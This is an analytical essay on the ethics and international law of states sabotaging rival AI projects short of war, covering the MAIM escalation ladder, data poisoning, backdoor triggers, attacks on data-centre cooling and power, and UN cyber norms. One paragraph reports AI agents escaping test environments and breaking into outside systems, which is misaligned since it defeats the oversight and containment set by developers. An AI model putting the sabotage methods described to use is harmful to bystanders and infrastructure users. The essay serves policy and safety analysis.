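# The Ethics of Sabotaging Rival AI Systems and Infrastructure Short of War

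## What counts as sabotaging a rival's AI short of war, and has it happened?

Sabotaging a rival's AI means deliberately damaging, disrupting or corrupting another state's AI systems or what they depend on, such as chips, data centres and electricity. The sabotage is short of war if the two states are not in armed conflict and the saboteur does not intend to start one. States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. The usual example is the Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, which targeted Iran's nuclear programme. Whether states may sabotage each other's AI is a newer question, and the debate so far is mostly about the United States and China.

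Much of that argument goes back to March 2025. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that states will not sit and watch while a rival builds AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival could then either dominate everyone else or lose control of what it had built. They expect threatened states to sabotage the project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, on the model of the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

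This kind of sabotage is morally difficult because it harms people with whom the saboteur is not at war. A data center used to train a feared model may also process a bank's payments.

### Spying, trade restrictions and open attack

Espionage differs from sabotage in that a spy who copies a file leaves the file in place and the machine running, even if the victim calls it an attack. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the American developer Anthropic accused several Chinese firms in September 2026 of harvesting its Claude models' answers to train their own models. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to operators linked to the technology company Alibaba. If the accusation is right, Anthropic lost some of its lead, but Claude kept working as before, so this was copying rather than sabotage. The accused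 are also companies, not states.

Spying can still be a first step toward sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study from the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes a scenario that the national security professionals interviewed for it considered a very real possibility. In this scenario, China watches an American laboratory come close to a breakthrough, copies what it needs, and only then starts to deniably sabotage the laboratory's further work.

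Export controls and bans also slow a rival, but a government imposes them openly, by withholding its own goods or refusing to buy the rival's. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove products of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from their systems. China protested the same week. The target of a published order can protest because it knows what happened and who did it, and the order doesn't involve breaking into anything.

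Some conduct is hard to classify. Harris and Harris expect China to stretch delivery times for the generators and transformers that American data centres need, without announcing a policy. They also report a claim by former counterintelligence and special operations personnel that Chinese entities covertly fund lawsuits by American environmental groups to delay data-centre construction, and that most of the groups don't know where the money comes from. Both tactics would be secret and intended to cause delay, but neither would damage or corrupt anything, so neither is sabotage in the strict sense. Shipping doctored transformers clearly would be. Anyone who thinks secrecy is the real wrong will find this distinction unsatisfying.

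Open attacks in wartime also fall outside the subject, because other rules govern them, but they give the best available evidence of what happens when data centres are damaged. Mint's *Decoded* describes Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 on two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, with damage to a third in Bahrain. It also describes reported Ukrainian strikes in October on three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex. The Yandex strikes interrupted email, payments and navigation. Six months after the Gulf strikes, Amazon said it could not restore customer data stored only at two of the affected sites, though most customers had recovered elsewhere from backups or other copies.

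### What an AI project depends on

Developers train a large model by running an enormous body of data through many thousands of specialised chips, often for months, while software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* summarises work by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory on what a country needs to do this. The researchers list chips, electricity, water, data and a skilled workforce, and treat each as something a rival can degrade.

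Chips come from very few places. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most AI processors, and when Harris and Harris wrote, almost all of its capacity for packaging them (joining the finished silicon to memory and power) was in Taiwan. Disrupting a chip factory would leave a rival's existing data centres running but deprive it of the hardware for its next, larger models.

The data centres are few and very big. Anthropic and Amazon use one in the Indiana town of New Carlisle that has as much computing power as roughly 471,000 high-end processors. It needs a great deal of cooling water, and its electricity demand is put at 751 megawatts. Disabling such a site would stop any training under way there and every other service on the same machines. Cutting off either the power or the water would be enough to shut the servers down.

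Training data and model weights are easier targets. Data poisoning, or placing corrupted examples in the training data, would leave the rival with a model that performs badly or misbehaves, perhaps without its makers noticing. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of corrupted examples needed stayed nearly constant however large the training set was, so poisoning even a large training set may take little effort. Tampering with the weights would spoil a model that had already taken months of computing to train, and deleting every copy would force the developer to train it again.

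The remaining target is the staff. Driving away, coercing or injuring researchers would slow everything else, because much of the knowledge is in their heads. Current and former researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight worth billions of dollars in efficiency can take ten minutes to explain to another expert.

Repair time probably matters more than repair cost. Harris and Harris report that many critical data-centre components are on back-order for years, so modest damage to one of them could idle an expensive building for months. That may be long enough for a state that only wants to delay a rival.

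### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the ways of disabling a rival's project as an escalation ladder, a term from nuclear strategy for a series of increasingly dangerous steps. They want rival powers to make these steps clear to each other in advance, so that nobody misreads a limited cyberattack and escalates needlessly.

The lowest rung of the escalation ladder is espionage, in which intelligence agencies read a developer's messages and study its facilities to find out what it is building, without damaging anything. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders, willing or extorted, tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The victim may blame bad luck. An overt cyberattack targets a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, and the victim is bound to notice. A kinetic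 attack is a physical strike on a data centre or its power supply, which Hendrycks and colleagues think leaders may contemplate but will probably not need. The highest rung is broader hostilities, which include attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

They mark thresholds between these rungs, but none of the thresholds is a line between peace and war. A rough one would run like this:

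| Rung | Can it fall short of war? |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Yes. It is also not sabotage. |
| Covert sabotage | Yes. Staying below the level of open conflict is much of its appeal. |
| Overt cyberattack | Sometimes. A day without cooling at one site is different from a regional blackout in winter. |
| Kinetic attack | Rarely. The attacker may intend a single blow, but the state it hits decides whether the matter ends there. |
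| Broader hostilities | No, once attacks begin. A threat alone can still fall short. |

The law has its own thresholds for force and armed attack, and they do not follow these rungs exactly.

Two features of the ladder matter for the ethics. First, Hendrycks and colleagues rank acts mainly by how visible and physical they are, not by how much harm they do. Secretly corrupted software that ends up in a hospital could hurt more people than an overt attack that wipes a research cluster, but it ranks lower. Physical damage by an unknown attacker is hard to place because it is both covert and kinetic. Second, they list the theft of model weights under covert sabotage. The owner still has the weights and can use them, so this is espionage in the ordinary sense. A government that accepted this classification could call its own sabotage a reply in kind when its rival had only stolen weights.

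### Discrimination, proportionality and necessity

Three moral tests come up again and again in arguments about harming others for a good end. All three are familiar from ordinary life.

Discrimination is the duty to direct harm only at targets that may rightly be harmed. A state sabotaging a rival's AI must therefore spare people and systems that have no part in the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar proposal, though their aim is to keep the standoff stable. They urge states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that merely run consumer services, and to demand inspections so that they can tell which is which. Whatever its motives, a state must be able to tell the two apart in order to discriminate.

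Proportionality requires that the harm an act causes not be excessive for the good it can be expected to do. An act that fails this test is wrong even if it is aimed at the right target and is the only means available. For example, if a shopkeeper can stop a boy from stealing a chocolate bar only by breaking his arm, he must let the boy go. Building large data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, would reduce the danger a strike poses to bystanders, but it would not protect customers who depend on the site from a distance.

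Necessity requires that no less harmful means would achieve the same legitimate end. Someone whose drive is blocked by a neighbour's car should ring the neighbour's bell before calling a tow truck. Hendrycks and colleagues apply a version of this test when they recommend that states improve their cyberattacks to avoid resorting to kinetic ones. But the test is too narrow if it only compares one kind of sabotage with a worse kind, because negotiation, inspection and export controls can also slow a rival.

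### The public record

As of late October 2026, no government has admitted to sabotaging a rival's AI in peacetime, and no published investigation has traced such an operation to a government. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but they mean that each side could disable the other's projects, not that either has done so. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat a world of mutual sabotage threats as one of four possible futures and call the thinking about it nascent.

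The closest thing to a reported attack comes from the Gladstone brothers. They told TIME in April 2025 that national security officials and data-centre operators had told them of an attack on a component of a top American technology company's AI data centre. If it had succeeded, it would have taken the whole facility offline for months. The brothers named neither the component nor the site, and TIME's account identifies no attacker. The claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence that states are already sabotaging rivals' AI, because it is second-hand, concerns a failed attack, and cannot be checked by outsiders.

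Harris and Harris's better-known figure is an estimate of what an attack could do: $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months. They based it on a November 2024 tour of a data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom judged that a strike could destroy a key component for under $20,000. When asked how long recovery would take, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." These are two people's spoken judgements about one building, and the method is redacted. Harris and Harris add that simple, cheap fittings would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack. The shortage of spare parts makes the long repair time believable, but the price is harder to assess.

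Harris and Harris warn of sabotage but also recommend it. They want any American superintelligence project to be part of an offensive effort that disrupts similar projects by adversaries.

The best-documented case of deliberate interference with AI training involves a company's own intern, not a foreign state. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August and described the target as a research project, according to Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project*. The scale is disputed. Rogelberg's headline gives a figure of $10 million in damages, but in Computing's *ByteDance fires intern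 for sabotage of AI project*, the company denies reports that the intern disrupted 8,000 GPUs, the processors used for training. The case does suggest that a junior insider can do real harm to a training run, which is the route Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind for covert sabotage.

DeepSeek is a weaker example. Smith writes in *The Morning After* that when its assistant reached the top of Apple's American app chart in January 2025, DeepSeek faced "large-scale malicious attacks" that threatened to slow new registrations. Smith names no culprit, and the reported trouble was with sign-ups, not model training.

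By the summer of 2026, break-ins by AI systems during tests had made sabotage harder to identify. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports that OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a repository for open-source models, and that an Anthropic model broke into outside organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. Neither company intended these break-ins, so they were not sabotage. But an intrusion at an AI company may now be the result of another company's experiment gone wrong rather than an attack by a hostile government or a criminal, and a state that retaliated before establishing the cause could hit someone who had not intended an attack.

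The lack of a confirmed case should count for rather little, as a piece of malware called fast16 suggests, because researchers worked out what it was for only some two decades after it was made. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found that it dates from 2005 and appears to have been meant for Iran's nuclear programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*. It introduced small, systematic errors into the results of engineering and simulation software, so the victim's calculations came out wrong while the programs seemed to work. A mention in leaked hacking tools of the US National Security Agency links it to American operations, but is not an admission.

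Degrading an AI training run would be similar, and perhaps easier to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. A laboratory whose new model turned out worse than expected might never learn whether it had been sabotaged or had made a mistake.

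## What do international law and agreed cyber norms forbid?

No treaty mentions the sabotage of AI systems, and international law has no rule against sabotage as such. An operation's legality depends on whether it counts as a use of force, coerces another government or, on a disputed view, simply enters that government's networks without permission. The law of armed conflict, which governs wartime strikes on data centres, does not apply short of war.

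Binding rules come from treaties, above all the UN Charter, and from custom, which becomes law when states consistently follow it because they believe the law requires it. Governments say little about their own cyber operations, so lawyers rely on the Tallinn Manual, a study of existing law that a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia convened experts to write. Its first edition (2013) dealt mainly with war, and its second (2017) added the law of peacetime. The manual is not binding, but Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, reviewed the positions states have since published and found that governments tend to rely on it. Schmitt edited the manual, so he has a stake in that finding, but the statements the paper quotes support it.

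### Force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. Rule 68 of the Tallinn Manual repeats this prohibition for cyber operations, and no state disputes that the Charter's ban covers them. Governments are less sure how severe the consequences of a cyber operation must be before it counts as force.

Under Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects, meaning the amount and kind of harm it does, are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be a use of force. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "scale and effects" in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, to identify armed attacks, and the Tallinn experts extended it to uses of force in general. Schmitt and Pakkam found no state that objects to the test, and NATO has included it in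 its doctrine.

Cyber operations are easiest to classify as a use of force when they involve physical damage. Poland's examples include permanent and significant damage to a power plant, and Israel's is a hack meant to make trains collide. The United States says that an operation would probably count as force if it directly causes death, injury or significant destruction. The method makes no difference, so a hacker who switches off a data centre's cooling and burns out thousands of processors may have used force, just as someone who bombed them would have.

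Much of the sabotage people discuss would break nothing, though. For such cases, the Tallinn experts listed factors that states would probably weigh in deciding whether an operation is a use of force, including how severe, immediate, direct and invasive it is, whether it has a military character, and what it targets. Only severity can settle the question by itself. An operation that reaches deep into a network but causes only temporary inconvenience would probably not be a use of force, while one that crippled a national economy might be.

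Governments had long agreed that economic pressure such as sanctions isn't force. Norway now says that digital sabotage of a state's banking system may be force, and the Netherlands and Denmark won't rule out the same for cyber operations that do very serious economic damage. None of them seems to mean one company's ruined training run, however expensive. But a saboteur who disables a data centre that also processes a country's payments could unintentionally come close to using force.

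Australia counts the indirect consequences an attacker could reasonably expect, as well as the direct ones. Indirect consequences are hard to predict when the target is an AI system. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) summarises a November 2025 workshop that considered what happens when a poisoned model writes code for other models or informs important decisions. (The institute studies the law of war at the US military academy at West Point.) The participants thought the damage could spread from system to system and become harder to trace at each step. They were mostly discussing wartime, but software errors spread in the same way in peacetime.

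Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that suffers an armed attack may use force in self-defence, provided its response is necessary and proportionate. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The United States has long taken the view that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. A saboteur who destroys part of an American data centre therefore risks a military response that the United States would consider lawful but the court might not. France accepts that a cyber operation against a nation's economy can, in certain circumstances, be an armed attack.

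Article 2(4) also covers threats. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court said that if a use of force would be unlawful, so is declaring a readiness to use it. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage. A government could perhaps hint at spoiling a rival's training runs without breaking Article 2(4), but it could not lawfully announce that it will bomb the rival's data centre if training continues.

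### Coercion and intrusion

The main restraint on acts below the threshold of force is the rule against intervention, which appears as Rule 66 in the Tallinn Manual. An act is intervention if it coerces another state in a matter that state may decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Whether to develop advanced AI, and how fast, is almost certainly such a matter, because no general treaty restricts it.

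Coercion is harder to define. On a narrow view, one state coerces another only by pressing its government into a choice it would not otherwise make. On a wider view, taking away the government's control over the matter is enough. Britain leans towards the wider view. In a 2022 speech, its attorney general gave the example of a cyber operation that stops power from reaching homes, hospitals and banks.

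Secretly ruining a training run counts as coercion only on the wider view, if at all, because the saboteur makes no demand and the victim may not know that anyone is interfering. An open threat to ruin the run unless the rival government stops is much closer to coercion in the ordinary sense, since its purpose is to change that government's decision. So a state that sabotages to deter may be in more legal trouble than one that only wants to cause delay.

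The last possible restraint is sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. Governments disagree over whether sovereignty is only the principle behind other rules or a rule in its own right, which a cyber operation can breach without force or coercion. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts governments into three camps.

France, Austria and the African Union, which has 55 member states, take the strictest position on sovereignty. They hold that any unauthorised access to computer systems on a state's territory is unlawful, whatever its effects. Japan and most Western states follow Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual, which treats sovereignty as a binding rule, but they require physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions such as elections. Britain does not accept that any such rule exists yet. The United States says only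 that a cyber operation may violate international law in certain circumstances.

Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law who has advised his government, explains these positions largely by self-interest. States that mostly get hacked want protection, while states that are good at hacking want freedom to operate. Lahmann (2022), in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace*, more bluntly calls the approach of the United States and its closest intelligence allies "cyber imperialism" and that of China, Russia and Iran "cyber-Westphalia", after the 1648 peace associated with the sovereign state.

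### When a state may break a rule in reply

When one state breaks a legal obligation it owes to another, the victim may sometimes respond with an act that would otherwise be illegal. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for such countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The victim may act only to make the other state stop or repair the harm, not to punish it. It should first call on the wrongdoer to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights before giving notice. The response must be proportionate to the injury and stay short of force. It should be reversible as far as possible, and it must end once the wrongdoer complies.

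These conditions make it hard to justify sabotaging an AI project out of fear of what it will produce, because building a powerful model breaks no general legal obligation. A state has a stronger case if the rival has unlawfully sabotaged that state's own models. Even then, pausing the rival's training run would be easier to defend than permanently corrupting the finished model.

The plea of necessity does not require a prior wrong. A state may invoke it if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if the breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the affected state. A state that helped to create the danger cannot invoke necessity.

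A state might plead necessity for sabotaging a rival that it believes is about to build an uncontrollable superintelligence. The peril would certainly be grave. But the state would have to show that the peril was imminent, when experts disagree by decades about the timing, and that no lawful step, including negotiation, could avert it. If it was racing to build the same kind of system, it would also have to explain why it had not contributed to the danger. Neither plea can excuse aggression.

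A government's view of sovereignty also limits how it can lawfully respond as a victim. Kurosaki imagines an adversary poisoning the data that Britain, the United States and Australia share in a joint military AI programme. Britain has declined to treat such an intrusion as a legal wrong in itself, so it would have no basis for countermeasures. Kurosaki thinks Britain could then only plead necessity, which is hard to support when the damage is hidden, or turn to unfriendly but lawful acts such as sanctions and expelling diplomats.

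That somewhat understates Britain's options. If an adversary can break into a network and corrupt data without violating international law, Britain needs no legal excuse to do the same in return. But it gives up the right to respond with an act it does consider illegal, and it can't join its allies in declaring that the adversary broke the law. *International Cybertorts* (Crootof, 2018) had already described the general problem. Most harmful state cyber operations are neither cybercrime nor cyberwarfare, so their victims have few effective responses that don't risk escalation, and usually bear the loss themselves.

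### Corn and Jensen on China's AI data

In *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen applied these rules to the sabotage of a rival's AI. They asked whether the United States could lawfully corrupt, manipulate or block access to the data on which China trains its systems. They chose data because China collects so much of it, which gives China an advantage that cyber operations might offset. A shorter version of their argument appears in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*.

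They think data poisoning is unlikely to be a use of force. Most cyber operations, including many that disrupt systems or deny access to them, fall below that threshold, and corrupted training examples normally injure nobody and destroy nothing. They accept that cyber sabotage can sometimes be a use of force. Many lawyers think the Stuxnet worm was, although no government has said so.

They find intervention harder to assess. They say that whether the operation is coercive depends on the outcome the United States intends. It may be coercive if the aim is to dictate China's actions or to deprive China of something that international law leaves to it. Neither the kind of data nor the act of corrupting it settles the question. Whether the data is public or private may affect whether it falls within the matters that China alone may decide. They also consider where the data came from and how valuable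 it currently is to AI development. They call for case-by-case analysis but acknowledge that there is very little state practice to guide it.

Corn and Jensen say the United States could not claim self-defence instead. China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so Article 51 gives no right to strike at it. In most cases, that development isn't a prohibited intervention against the United States either, so countermeasures are also unavailable.

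Even so, they do not conclude that the United States must leave China's data alone. An operation needs a legal excuse only if it breaks a rule, and they find no rule that makes cyber sabotage or espionage unlawful in itself. An operation that stays below the use of force and avoids coercion could therefore be legal. They say they are not advocating such operations.

Their point about self-defence is the strongest part of the analysis. Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, complains that the UN Charter hardly regulates how states prepare for war in peacetime, including the weapons they develop. If building weapons is usually not an attack, training a general-purpose model is even less likely to count as one. Lubin thinks lawyers should fill this gap in the law, but a state cannot base a claim of self-defence on a rule that does not yet exist.

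The conclusion about force is sound if the sabotage only leaves a model worse than its makers hoped, but it is less certain if the model will help run a hospital or an air-traffic system, because the saboteur could expect people to get hurt.

The comparison with espionage is the argument's weak point, because the lack of a specific rule against sabotage doesn't make it lawful if a general rule covers it. No specific law forbids ruining a neighbour's cake, but entering her kitchen uninvited to do it is still trespass. If sovereignty is a binding rule, it would forbid sabotage in much the same way.

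### States that treat sovereignty as a rule

Corn had earlier argued, together with Robert Taylor, that sovereignty does not by itself bar cyber operations that stay below the threshold of intervention. Corn was then a senior lawyer at the US Defense Department, and Taylor had been one. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, a reply in the same journal symposium, defended sovereignty as a binding rule and said that Corn and Taylor presumably wanted to preserve the department's freedom to act. Corn and Jensen's chapter discusses sovereignty but bases its stated conclusion only on force and intervention.

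If the African Union and France are right, much of what Corn and Jensen have in mind is illegal. A saboteur would violate China's sovereignty just by breaking into a Chinese developer's network, even before corrupting any files.

The case would be harder to judge for states that look for harm. As Kurosaki explains, a poisoned model can behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and standard safety training may fail to remove the fault. Nobody can demonstrate a loss of functionality until the fault shows, perhaps years later, although one could argue that the model was defective from the start. Britain would see no breach of sovereignty, and Kurosaki doubts that secret poisoning would count as intervention either, since it leaves a government free to choose its policies. Corn and Jensen's conclusion is therefore acceptable under Britain's position, arguable under Japan's and wrong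 under France's.

It would also be wrong in Beijing, which has championed "cyber sovereignty" since 2015 even though other governments regularly accuse it of hacking. Kurosaki cites the Nicaragua judgment to argue that a customary rule erodes when states claim that the conduct it forbids is lawful, but stays intact when a state breaks it and denies having done so. By this reasoning, China's record does not weaken its legal position. Saboteurs nearly always keep quiet or deny everything, so the long history of peacetime sabotage that Corn and Jensen recount shows that sabotage is common, but is poor evidence that states accept it as legal.

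Kurosaki expects customary law to move towards the strict view. He may be right, but a majority of states cannot create custom by voting for it, and the states that conduct the most cyber operations have not accepted that view. For now, a competent government lawyer could defend either answer. However, a legal theory that permits the United States to tamper with Chinese training data also permits China to tamper with American data.

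The strict view also has gaps that matter particularly for AI. Developers collect much of their training data from the public web. Kurosaki cites research showing that for $60 an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models. A saboteur that plants corrupted pages on its own websites, where a rival's software downloads them, has not entered anyone's network without permission. Sovereignty is also territorial. If a Chinese company trains its model in a rented data centre in Malaysia, a break-in there violates Malaysia's sovereignty, and China may have no complaint under this rule.

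### The UN cyber norms

Alongside the law, states have agreed on eleven norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts wrote them in 2015, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Four are directly relevant to the sabotage of AI.

Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages such infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use in providing services to the public. The condition about international law weakens the norm considerably, because a government that thinks its operation is legal can say that the norm doesn't cover it. The dispute then returns to the argument about sovereignty.

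Under the supply chain norm, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of technology products and to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions. A government that ships doctored chips to a rival plainly acts against this norm. It is less clear whether a public dataset counts as a product, although developers download and reuse datasets much as they do software.

States should also not harm the information systems of another state's authorised emergency response teams, which help organisations recover from cyberattacks, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. An attack on a data centre may therefore be worse under the norms if the attacker also disables the team the operators would call for help. Under the norm on territory, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. This matters because attackers often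 route operations through servers in third countries. The norm does not require a government to know about everything that passes through its networks.

These norms are voluntary. A state that ignores them may face criticism and lose trust, but it has not broken the law for that reason alone. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) still describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding, and notes the need to secure AI systems and their training data. A working group open to all UN member states adopted the report in July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that states confirmed international law, particularly the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace and agreed to keep discussing how it applies.

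The General Assembly established the working group's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, in December 2025, and it held its first substantive session in July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes how the body inherited the eleven norms and the old disagreement about them. Some states want to implement what exists, while others want new binding obligations. Russia pressed for binding agreements at the July session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The body decides by consensus, so any state can block a change.

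States also did not give the legal questions their own forum. An earlier draft included a group on international law, but European states and the United States worried that it would become a place to propose a treaty (Global Partners Digital, 2025), and the next draft left it out. Two other groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping states build their capacity, will first meet on 7–11 December 2026. The Mechanism's chair also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, which may help put AI on the agenda. As of October 2026, however, states have not agreed on any norm that deals specifically with sabotaging AI.

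### Are AI data centres critical infrastructure?

Each state decides which infrastructure it designates as critical. An earlier UN working group affirmed this in its 2021 report and listed medical facilities, financial services, energy, water, transport and sanitation as possible examples. AI isn't on that list, but a government can still designate it as critical.

Some have started to do so. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and its AI plan describes AI computing facilities as "critical strategic assets". In the United States, Kurosaki notes, an executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems as critical national infrastructure. In testimony to a congressional committee, Jensen (not the co-author of the chapter on China's data) urged Congress to treat AI companies the same way. He also recommended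 offensive operations against states that systematically steal American intellectual property.

Leaving the choice to each state has a drawback, because a government could designate all its AI laboratories, including one that builds weapons, and then complain that any interference violates the norm. Nobody has the authority to overrule it, and a rival could equally refuse to take the designation seriously.

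The norm covers both intentional damage to critical infrastructure and interference that impairs its services to the public. Burning out the processors at a data centre designated as critical infrastructure would count as damage, whatever they were computing. Secretly spoiling a training run at a site with no outside customers would damage no equipment and interrupt no public service, so it may fall outside the norm. An attack on a nearby power plant is a much clearer case, because almost every government lists energy as critical infrastructure and an outage would directly affect the public.

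### The rules applied to four cases

In each case below, a state acts against a rival in peacetime. The poisoned data makes a model perform badly. The degraded training run wastes months of computing but leaves the machines intact. The attack on cooling shuts down one AI data centre. The power plant supplies both a data centre and the surrounding region. "Strict view" means that unauthorised access is enough to breach sovereignty, and "harm view" means that the intrusion must also cause damage, loss of functionality or interference with government functions. Britain recognises no separate breach of sovereignty in any of the four cases.

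| Rule | Poisoned data | Degraded training run | Cyberattack on cooling | Cyberattack on a shared power plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force | Unlikely, unless the saboteur could expect the model to injure people | Unlikely | Unlikely for a brief shutdown; likely if it destroys much of the equipment | Likely if it causes lasting damage or deaths; unclear for a short outage |
| Armed attack | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Only if the destruction is grave, though the US threshold is lower | Possible if many people die or the damage is severe |
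| Prohibited intervention | Disputed; depends on what the saboteur intends | Disputed; stronger if the project is a government's own | Stronger if the attacker demands that the project stop | Likely on the wider view of coercion |
| Sovereignty | Strict view: breach if the saboteur breaks in, but perhaps not if it plants data on the public web. Harm view: hard to prove until the model fails | Strict view: breach. Harm view: arguable | Breach on both views | Breach on both views |
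| Countermeasure | Only in reply to a prior legal wrong; hard to reverse | Only in reply to a prior legal wrong; a pause is easier to defend than lasting corruption | Only in reply to a prior legal wrong, and only below force | Ruled out if it is force; otherwise probably excessive |
| Plea of necessity | Very hard to establish | Very hard to establish | Very hard to establish | Harder still, because electricity is an essential interest of the other state |
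| UN cyber norms (voluntary) | May conflict with the supply-chain norm | May escape the infrastructure norm if no public service suffers | Conflicts with the infrastructure norm if the state has designated the site and the attack is unlawful | Conflicts with the infrastructure norm if the attack is unlawful |

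## Which moral rules apply when there is no war?

A lawful operation can still be wrong, so a government also has to ask whether it ought to go ahead. Philosophers have mostly considered this question in the context of war. On the traditional view, a soldier may kill an enemy soldier who is asleep, and a pilot may bomb a munitions factory knowing that some people living next door will die. In peacetime, both would be murder. A police officer should arrest a suspect if possible, and may shoot only to stop a serious threat.

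Sabotaging a rival's AI fits neither the rules of war nor the rules of policing. The rules of war seem to permit too much, because there is no war and the people affected are mostly engineers and customers. But police cannot serve a warrant on a foreign government's laboratory, so the rules of policing seem too restrictive.

Philosophers have offered four main answers, which a simple case helps to compare. Suppose one state's intelligence service secretly tampers with a rival's training run. After three months of training, the laboratory has a model that barely works. Nobody is hurt, the chips still run, and the engineers blame themselves. The service acted because its government feared what the rival would do with a better model. Assume for now that the fear was reasonable.

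### Jus ad vim

In the preface to a later edition of *Just and Unjust Wars*, probably the best-known modern book on the ethics of war, the American philosopher Michael Walzer distinguished "measures short of war", such as no-fly zones, pinpoint air strikes and CIA operations, from war itself. He thought it common sense that the two differ, even though international law may treat both as acts of war, because limited force lacks war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. He called the rules for limited force jus ad vim, Latin for the just use of force, and said they should be more permissive than the rules for going to war, though not overly so. The magazine Providence (2021) describes jus ad vim as a third moral framework, distinct from those of war and peace and not confined to fighting terrorists.

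Walzer left only a sketch, which Brunstetter and Braun tried to turn into a theory in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim* (2013). They mainly had American drone strikes in mind and left cyberattacks for later research, so anyone who applies their rules to sabotaging an AI training run is extending them.

Brunstetter and Braun start with the traditional conditions for going to war, which include a just cause, last resort, proportionality and a proper authority, and adjust each one. They widen just cause so that a state may use limited force in reply to wrongs that would not justify a war, such as an attack on its embassy or the kidnapping of its citizens. The state must still try peaceful means first, and the threat must be imminent. If limited force fails, that does not show that war is justified, because they see limited force as an alternative to war rather than a step towards it.

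Brunstetter and Braun also make the principle of discrimination, which protects civilians, stricter for limited force than it is in war. Many theorists of war excuse some civilian deaths as unintended side effects, and a few would let a state break the rules in a supreme emergency. Brunstetter and Braun reject both exceptions for limited force because the provocation is smaller and the weapons are more predictable.

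The one new condition for limited force is the probability of escalation. If limited force will probably lead to war, the state has to meet the stricter rules for war instead. It must also keep reassessing that risk, because an operation that looked safe at first may look reckless a few months later.

Spoiling the training run seems to do well on discrimination, since it injures nobody. It does worse on the other conditions. The rival has attacked no embassy and kidnapped no one. The danger is what somebody might later do with the finished model, so the threat is hard to call imminent. The risk of escalation depends on whether the rival finds out, which the saboteur cannot know in advance. Brunstetter and Braun would also require approval from the UN Security Council in most cases, but let states argue for exceptions. An intelligence service can't ask the Council to approve a secret operation,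 and the United States and China can each veto any proposal aimed at them.

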